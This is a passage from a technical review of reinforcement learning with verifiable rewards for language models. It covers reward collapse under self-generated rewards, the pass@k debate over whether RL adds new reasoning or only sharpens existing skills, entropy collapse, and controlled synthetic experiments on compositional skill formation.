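Both rewards assume that the answers a model prefers tend to be right. Suppose 40% of rollouts give one wrong answer and 35% give the correct one. The reweighting formula for RL with a KL penalty still applies, but the most common answer is rewarded instead of the correct one. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 99% of the time and the correct one 0.6%. The reward is reliable only while the correct answer leads, so *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often each problem's leading answer changes.

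The early gains do not last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with the answer key on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They also tuned the settings of five self-generated rewards, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

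The collapse took different forms:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability shrinks with every token. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding its confidence. Its answers changed between right and wrong on only three of them, and on the rest it became surer of its first answer. In another test, training on any one of six problems that the model kept getting wrong corrected its answers to two problems it had not trained on. Greater confidence helps wherever the model's preferred answer is already right, even if its preferred answer to the training problem is wrong.

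This spread from one problem to another can also do harm. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that problems influence one another during such training and that collapse worsens as the training set grows. He and colleagues found that small training sets avoided collapse, so they recommend self-generated rewards for adapting a model to a few questions. For longer training they favour checks that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as running a program or testing a proposed integral numerically.

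### Controls for claims about reasoning

The simplest control is to repeat the training with random rewards and leave everything else unchanged. *Spurious Rewards* recommends this, along with tests on several model families. By this measure, about 8 of the 29 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 depend on knowing the right answers. Researchers need several runs with each type of reward, because the best of eight random-reward runs can look like a breakthrough.

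Test problems should be newer than the model's training data, or generated by a program, so that the model can't recall leaked answers. Mao and colleagues' results show that the random-reward run is still needed even with such problems.

A fair measure of the gain from RL compares the trained model with the model before RL, using the prompt that worked best for the earlier model. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that much of the model's apparent gain from RL only brought it up to the score it already had without the usual chat formatting.

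Rahman and colleagues' experiments with step scorers also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so part of the gain from training with the answer key might have appeared under almost any reward. The best step scorer's lead over the answer key is harder to dismiss because both runs started from the same model.

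## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

A random-reward control shows how much of a gain depends on knowing the right answers, but not whether the trained model can solve problems it could not solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, and much later work responds to it.

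### Curves that cross

On six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with zero-RL versions that other groups had released. They also tested coding and visual mathematics, using starting models that were already instruction-tuned. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The mathematics tests used 128 to 1,024 samples per problem.

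The curves crossed in all three areas. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 for testing. The figures are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
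|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps raised test accuracy by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 raised accuracy by three points and lowered coverage by more than four. Five other RL algorithms also left test coverage close to its starting value, between 67.0% and 69.7%. Early training looks like nearly pure sharpening, and most of the coverage loss came from continuing after most of the accuracy gains had been made.

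On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

### Whether the base model would have written the same solutions

A model could solve the same problems by a new method. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity:

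exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t))

where T is the number of tokens and P(y_t) is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one half. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities at the low end of the range for its own answers, so they looked like things it would readily write.

This evidence is weak because it comes from 16 answers by each model to two AIME problems, and because a rare but decisive step can have little effect on an average over tokens. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, even though the base model would choose that token once in 10,000 attempts.

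Sampling a base model many times tests more directly whether it can already solve a problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. However, these problems were not very hard for it, since it solved them 23.5% of the time in a single random sample. The same paper finds that longer training can add a modest amount of real reasoning skill.

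Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every number of attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (*The Invisible Leash?*, 2025) made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or the RL algorithm DAPO. On Minerva, the RL model led with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL model 55.2%. SFT kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL narrowed it on four and widened it on both AIME tests. This fits Li and Liu's argument about the source of the candidate answers.

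### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k checks only final answers, so lucky guesses inflate it. On a four-choice question, random guessing is right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and even uniform random guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tested a model on multiple-choice questions about mock politeness. After RL, the model's pass@16 was 31.4 points above its ordinary accuracy, but correcting for chance reduced the gap to 4.2 points.

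Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than pass@k that requires at least one attempt with both a correct answer and sound reasoning. Because there were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read, they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. The base model caught up on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

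The paper also explains why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share s of rollouts is sound, the average GRPO advantages are

sound: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ
unsound: −s(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With α at 0.9, β at 0.3 and s at 0.2, these are +0.97 and −0.24. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average.

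The theorem is compatible with sharpening, because it describes sound reasoning that the model already samples and that training makes more common. The case for something more rests on the AIME results, and several facts weaken it:

- Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They removed 12 AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 behaved much as before.
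- They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.
- Guessing can hardly produce a program that passes every test, and the curves crossed for code too.
- Wen and colleagues count reasoning as sound only if it is complete. A judge may therefore reject a terse but valid solution from the base model and accept a longer one from the trained model.

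The stricter measure showed a smaller benefit from training on the other benchmarks. The base model soon solved most of the easier problems with sound reasoning, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base model's late gains on AIME, but not the general pattern.

### Longer and more varied training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that the experiments might also have stopped too soon. As Wen and colleagues summarise their argument, earlier studies may have trained on one subject, such as mathematics, and ended before real exploration could begin. The ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, with a KL penalty and a reference model that they replaced periodically. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model failed at every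 number of attempts they tried.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues retested the ProRL models, drawing between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question and recording which questions each model solved at least once. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. Many of ProRL's large gains turned out to be sharpening, meaning that training made correct answers more likely on questions the starting model could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model was right on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts.

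On three kinds of puzzle, including BoxNet and a harder graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model kept its lead over its starting model at the largest number of attempts shown. It fell behind on other tasks. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with the starting model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3% with 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the trained model.

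The totals for six trained models follow. A question is "gained" if only the trained model solved it and "lost" if only its starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
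| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Even two identical models would show some gains and losses, because a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of samples and miss it in another, but the two counts would be roughly equal. A split of 48 to 175 is much more uneven than chance would likely produce, while 16 to 23 could easily be chance. The larger models also had little coverage left to gain, because their starting models already solved most of the questions.

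ProRL's claim therefore holds for a few kinds of puzzle but not in general. These puzzles may have been scarce in the model's earlier training, which would leave more for RL to add, but the retest did not measure this. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison is weak evidence about what RL does for a true base model.

Reports differ on when coverage grows. In the Ring-Zero experiment it rose early and then levelled off, while *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that it can shrink first and expand with prolonged training. When Wu and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with DAPO, its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. After 30 steps the model solved 13 problems it had not solved before training and no longer solved 22 that it had. By the end it had gained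 5 and lost 61.

### Entropy collapse

One explanation for the losses is that RL makes models too sure of themselves. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ q(a) log q(a)

where q(a) is the probability of each option. It is zero when one option has all the probability. As *R^3* (2026) recounts, Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that entropy collapses early in RL, which limits exploration and stops performance from improving. Verma describes a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of successful attempts, the model then explores less and finds fewer new successes, and further training reinforces an even narrower set.

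Cui and colleagues also found a rule for when this happens. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, applies it to final answers, where an update of size η changes the entropy by about

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log q(a), A(a))

with A(a) the advantage of answer a. Entropy falls when the answers that gain are already the probable ones. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.8. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8, the covariance is +0.22 and entropy falls. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises. Most problems that produce any signal are of the first kind, so total entropy goes down.

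*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that the models whose entropy collapses most also have the least reliable confidence.

Low entropy only partly explains why the trained model covers fewer problems. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then covered slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Wu and colleagues found that a model's wording can become more varied while its final answers become less varied. In the ProRL model, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

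### Four layers of error

Fan sorts a model's errors by what it would take to remove them. He first lowers the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, then takes a majority vote over 16 answers, then uses an answer key to pick a correct one from the 16 if there is one. The errors removed at each step form three layers, and the problems with no correct answer in 16 samples form a fourth. The four layers add up exactly to the error rate of a single attempt at temperature 1.0. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps and measured the layers on MATH-500.

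| Errors removed by | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A lower temperature | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| A majority vote | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| An answer key that picks from the 16 | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| None of these | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total | 61.2 | 48.6 |

The entire gain came from preventing errors that the original model could have avoided without further training. The original model scored 68.0% with a lower temperature and a vote, while the trained model scored 51.4% on one ordinary attempt. Voting takes 16 times as many answers, so the training still saves compute.

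To explain the pattern, Fan treats the spread of a model's answers as a forecast of the correct one. Let q* be the probability of the correct answer. The forecast's squared error is the squared shortfall on the correct answer plus the squares of the probabilities of all the wrong ones:

(1 − q*)² + Σ_wrong q(a)² = 1 − 2q* + Σ q(a)²

where the sum on the right runs over every answer. One minus this error is the Brier score, 2q* − Σ q(a)². Since pass@1 is simply q*, adding and subtracting half the sum of squares gives

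pass@1 = ½ (2q* − Σ q(a)²) + ½ Σ q(a)²

One of the two parts of pass@1 is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which is the chance that two samples give the same answer. Pass@1 therefore partly rewards agreement, whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, if a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of agreement is 0.52, and it rises to 0.82 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

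This matters when a model can't tell problems apart. Suppose a group of problems looks alike to the model, but the answer is A for 70% of them and B, because of a subtle condition, for the rest. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected pass@1 is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q is 1. It then gets 70% right and never solves a B problem. The expected Brier score is highest at q = 0.7, where the model is right only 58% of the time on one attempt but solves a B problem within 16 attempts 99.7% of the time. Fan proves that half the sum of squares is the only term of its kind, up to a constant, that one can remove from pass@1 to make the honest forecast the best one.

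If the model can tell the problems apart, the conflict disappears, because being certain of each correct answer maximises both parts. This is why the reweighting formula for a single prompt predicts no losses, even though they occur in real training runs. The model uses the same parameters for all the problems, so updates from many problems whose usual answer is right also strengthen the usual answer where it is wrong.

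The measurements only partly support the account. GRPO clearly failed to help on problems where correct answers were in the minority, but the share of such problems grew by just 1.2 points, or about six problems, in one run of a small model. Pass@16 did not fall on MATH-500, though it dropped from 56.7% to 53.7% on harder competition problems.

### Remedies and their costs

If training on pass@1 narrows the answers, developers could train on pass@k instead. For one problem with success probability p, the gradient is

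∇[1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

This is the usual gradient ∇p multiplied by a weight that depends on p. For k = 16, the weight is 13.8 when p is 0.01, 3.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.0005 when p is 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and almost ignores those it solves half the time.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) shows why rare successes matter for coverage. If training raises a success probability from 0.1 to 0.12, pass@1 goes up by two points and pass@512 hardly changes, because it was already close to 100%. The same relative increase from 0.001 to 0.0012 adds almost nothing to pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 40% to 46%.

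Training on pass@k can also spread the answers too widely. Fan considers a group of indistinguishable problems with three possible answers, which are correct 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the time. The best policy for pass@1 always gives the answer that is most often correct, while the best policy for pass@4 gives the three answers about 51%, 33% and 16% of the time, which is flatter than the true distribution.

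His own method, proper scoring policy optimization (PSPO), trains on the Brier score. Each rollout earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. If four of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, one is correct and three are wrong in different ways, each of the four earns −3/7, the correct one earns 1 and the other three earn 0. Unlike GRPO, PSPO still provides a training signal when every rollout fails, because it penalizes the most common wrong answer, although the signal doesn't indicate what to try instead. In the last fifth of training, PSPO gradually restores the missing term to improve single-attempt accuracy.

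Fan tested these objectives only in two simulations, each with five possible answers per problem. In one, the model cannot tell which problems have unusual answers. In the other, it can learn to, but ten times more slowly than it learns to favour the usual answer. The MaxRL objective approximates the logarithm of the success probability.

| Objective | No distinction possible: pass@1 (%) | No distinction possible: pass@16 (%) | Slow learning: pass@1 (%) | Slow learning: pass@16 (%) |
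|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 81.7 | 49.0 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 64.4 | 64.5 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 64.3 | 64.6 | 77.6 | 90.8 |
| MaxRL | 60.5 | 71.8 | 75.9 | 96.1 |
| PSPO, Brier score only | 46.6 | 90.3 | 72.3 | 97.8 |
| PSPO, both stages | 62.3 | 70.8 | 75.4 | 95.8 |

Every gain in coverage reduces accuracy when the model can't distinguish the problems. If it can learn to distinguish them, most of this tradeoff disappears, and even GRPO increases coverage. In that case MaxRL slightly beats the full version of PSPO on both measures, so the simulations are stronger evidence for changing the objective than for using PSPO in particular. It is unknown which simulation is closer to a large language model.

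The simpler remedies have mixed results in real models. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that a higher sampling temperature during training delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it. Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, which improved coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They also tried a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. This is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. ProRL also used a KL penalty but combined it with resets of the reference model, so the two results are hard to compare.

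### Small models and the strongest systems

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods and suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might change it. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the largest in the ProRL retest had 14 billion. The tasks were mostly short math and coding problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was about 20 times as large as the largest of these models and trained for more than 20 times as many steps as the longest run in Yue and colleagues' table.

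Developers' own comparisons have produced conflicting results. According to Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek's 2024 GRPO paper was the first to report that RL raised pass@1 without raising pass@k. NVIDIA's AceReason team reported that RL also raised pass@k, with gains at up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting lead on recent coding problems, and concluded that the base model had probably been guessing. In the later retest, the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model lost twice as many questions as it gained. The tests covered different questions, so both findings could be right.

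The strongest systems of 2026 have proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, which makes it unlikely that training on existing text tightly limits what models can do. These proofs don't establish how much RL contributed, however, because a new proof can combine familiar steps and these systems may sample and search far more than any of the experiments above did. To measure RL's contribution, a developer would have to test the pre-RL model on the same problems with the same amount of compute.

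## Controlled experiments on when new skills form

We can only say that a model learned something new from rewards if we know what it could do before. Nobody knows this for a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text, because a method that seems to appear during RL may come from a textbook or forum post in the pretraining data. Some researchers therefore invent tasks that exist nowhere else, such as shortening words in a made-up grammar, and control which parts of the task they include at each stage of training.

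### Arithmetic problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic stories. A program generates a graph of quantities and the operations that connect them, then turns it into text. In a simple story, a city might have 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, and the model must find the total. The number of operations determines the difficulty, and the program can also turn the same graph into a story about animals in a zoo.

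The program can check the working against the graph. An answer counts as correct only if the final number and every required intermediate quantity are right, so lucky guesses can't inflate pass@k as they can on ordinary benchmarks.

The researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the model could solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained it with GRPO on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations).

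On problems from the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever training set it used. Yue and colleagues saw the same sharpening on mathematics benchmarks. On longer problems, the results depended on the training set. RL on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15–20 operations, which were longer than any the model had trained on. Training on problems the model had already mastered, or could almost never solve, helped much less.

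Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute, because pretraining already covers ordinary mathematics and code well and leaves RL little to add. They advise developers to train on problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves within many, and to reselect the problems as the model improves.

A second experiment tested whether skill carries over to a new kind of story. Pretraining included a first kind with 2 to 20 operations and a second kind with only 2, and the researchers varied the second kind's share. RL then used both kinds equally, at all lengths. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn it during RL. At 1%, RL raised pass@128 by up to 60 points, and the model could handle the second kind even with 20 operations. On the harder problems, its correct solutions often had structures unlike those it had seen in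 the first kind.

One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and the difference between the two is large for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

### Mid-training and checked steps

In the same setting, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. They estimate that RL on N problems costs as much as ordinary training on

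(5/3) × N × r × L

tokens, where r is the number of rollouts per problem and L the maximum length. With six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, one RL problem costs as much as about 20,500 tokens of mid-training.

Mid-training and RL both used problems with 11–14 operations. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, those with 15–20 operations. Allocating 80% of the compute to RL worked best on these hardest problems, while allocating 20% gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations. The comparison favors mid-training because its data contain complete solutions to problems that the model has to solve by trial and error during RL.

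The researchers also tried a reward that weighted the final answer at 0.2 and the share of correct steps at 0.8. Process rewards of this kind raised pass@1 on problems with 15–20 operations by four to five points. A stricter version, which rewarded the answer only if every step was right, also helped. These results are better than those of most attempts to reward steps, but the checker here is always right about which quantities a solution needs. The test also requires correct steps, so a model rewarded only for answers is graded partly on something it wasn't trained to do.

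### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 string-transforming functions to an existing language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, each prompt gave the model a function's code and one string, and the model worked out the output. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so it had to learn what each named function did.

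Suppose g removes vowels and f removes any letter that repeats the one before it. For x = "peppers", g(x) is "ppprs" and f(g(x)) is "prs". Applying f first gives "pepers" and then "pprs", so the model must know what each function does and apply them in the right order.

In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and the input string, and received an outcome reward. The researchers trained on one group of functions and tested on compositions from another. For comparison, they used rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them.

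| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions (%) | Accuracy, three functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL that included pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to about 15%. With five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand attempts. This is the opposite of the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues reported. With one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, so a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide a new skill.

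The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown by fine-tuning solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on string functions, including pairs of them, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had not learned basic Countdown failed completely.

Before RL on pairs, most failures came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they were nested. Afterwards, the model never ignored a function, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong.

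Some of this may be recovery of an old skill. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested function calls, and training on 116,000 single-function examples may have taught the model to stop after one function. But recovery alone doesn't easily explain why imitating correct answers to the same pairs worked so badly.

### Whether examples of composition must come first

Another experiment led to a different conclusion. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, where 7 + 5 gives 1, with scrambled symbols in place of the numbers. In their composition problems, the answer to each part feeds into the next. When supervised fine-tuning included some two-part problems, RL on problems with three to five parts substantially improved performance. Without the two-part problems, RL didn't improve performance, although the model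 could solve each part separately. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, which uses an artificial programming language with 119 basic operations, also concludes that composition originates in supervised training.

The results may conflict because the studies started RL on problems of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with two-part problems, which their model could already solve some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of at least three parts. A model that can't yet join two parts will rarely join three, so their model may have had almost no successes to learn from. RL on two-part problems without earlier examples would test this explanation.

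Their main experiment supports the view that RL is limited in the new skills it can produce. Some problems give a number and ask for the result of several operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned models on problems with 2–5 steps, using one method or both, then tested them on problems with 6–9 steps.

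| Methods in fine-tuning | Before RL (%) | After RL on 2–5 steps (%) | After RL on 6–9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that could use both methods learned which to use for each kind of problem. Neither of the other models discovered the method it lacked, even though that method would have earned more reward. RL improved the methods themselves only when it used harder problems than fine-tuning did.

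### More reliable steps, or a new skill?

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RL can make unsolvable problems solvable just by making each step more reliable. If a problem needs M steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole solution succeeds with probability p^M. For a ten-step problem, raising p from 80% to 98% raises the chance of success from about 11% to about 82%.

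| Steps | Success at 80% per step | Success at 98% per step | Pass@128 at 80% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | about 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% | about 100% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 36% | 0.2% |

With 10 steps, the change looks like sharpening because the weaker model also finds the answer within 128 attempts, but with 50 steps the same change looks like a new skill.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight after training. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. The training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some operations they had already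 mastered.

The authors count these gains as new capabilities. But in one of their examples, a five-step problem with a 30% success rate per step, the untrained model succeeds 0.24% of the time and would probably find the answer within 1,024 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 70% raises the overall rate to 17%. This is a large improvement for users, but the model is still applying operations it already knew, so "more reliable" describes the change better than "new". The distinction matters less at 50 steps, where the weaker model would need about 70,000 attempts per success.

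Reliability doesn't explain everything either. After RL on single functions, the model in the string experiment got about 90% of them right. Multiplying those accuracies predicts 81% for two functions combined and 73% for three, but actual accuracy was below 25% for two and near zero for three. Multiplication gives the right prediction only if the model already knows how to chain the steps. Adding up several terms in order is familiar from pretraining, which may be why training on single steps was enough in the algebra experiment.

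The shape of a problem also affects when models learn to solve it. In *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora draw Countdown solutions as trees to separate the ability to combine skills from the ability to handle longer problems. The expressions ((10 − 2) × 5) + 3 and 3 + (5 × (10 − 2)) contain the same operations, so counting steps would not distinguish them, but the first tree is deeper on the left and the second on the right. An earlier version, *How does RL induce skill composition?*, reports that models master shallow, balanced trees first and remain unreliable on right-heavy ones, even at the same depth as some left-heavy trees.

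### Shortcuts that were not in the pretraining data

A stricter test of novelty is whether a model uses a kind of step that was absent from its training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built such a test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, first presented as *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They pretrained a small transformer on a grammar in which each of 20 letters can expand into one or more strings. For example, "a" can expand to "qs", "q" to "nd" and "s" to "iq". The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

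In RL, the model has to shrink a word to a single letter. It can apply one rule at a time, shrinking "ndiq" to "qiq", then to "qs", then to "a". But answers are limited to 256 tokens, so harder words require shortcuts. The model can apply two separate rules at once, turning "ndiq" directly into "qs", or merge two successive steps, turning "qiq" directly into "a". Pretraining contains neither kind of shortcut. The reward depends only on the final letter and the format of the steps, so an answer with an invalid rewrite can also earn it.

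With 1,024 attempts per word, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 words at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third, and none at the two hardest. After RL, the model could solve words at the hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the first three. At first, RL mostly made ordinary contractions more reliable. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary steps by about iteration 12,500. The model increasingly reused merged steps it had found earlier.

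Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at the start but then levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. The difference comes from the failed rollouts, which GRPO uses and rejection fine-tuning throws away. Suppose n of G rollouts succeed, and a particular rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO makes the rewrite more likely only if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

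is positive. If two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning sees only the success and copies the invalid rewrite along with everything else.

Whether shortcuts appeared also depended on the pretraining data. They spread during RL when that data often contained several contractions in a row. In a control experiment, the data had a comparable share of contractions but fewer consecutive ones, and RL produced few shortcuts, so practice with single contractions was not enough.

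The token limit makes these results less dramatic than they sound, because the pretrained model might have solved some of the hardest words if it had had room for a longer answer. RL taught it to do in one step what had taken it two or more. That is still a new kind of step, and the researchers could check that the model had not learned it in pretraining.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits in at most 128 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time, with invented names for the gates. The model then solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit the limit, but it rarely solved those with longer step-by-step solutions, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions used valid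 shortcuts.

The new skill carried over only to close relatives of the training problems. The model correctly used two shortcuts in all 42 test circuits where they applied, and it used a related shortcut, which training had never required, in seven of nine. It did not use a differently structured rule, that "(X and Y) or X" equals X, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have helped.

### Moving the boundary in stages

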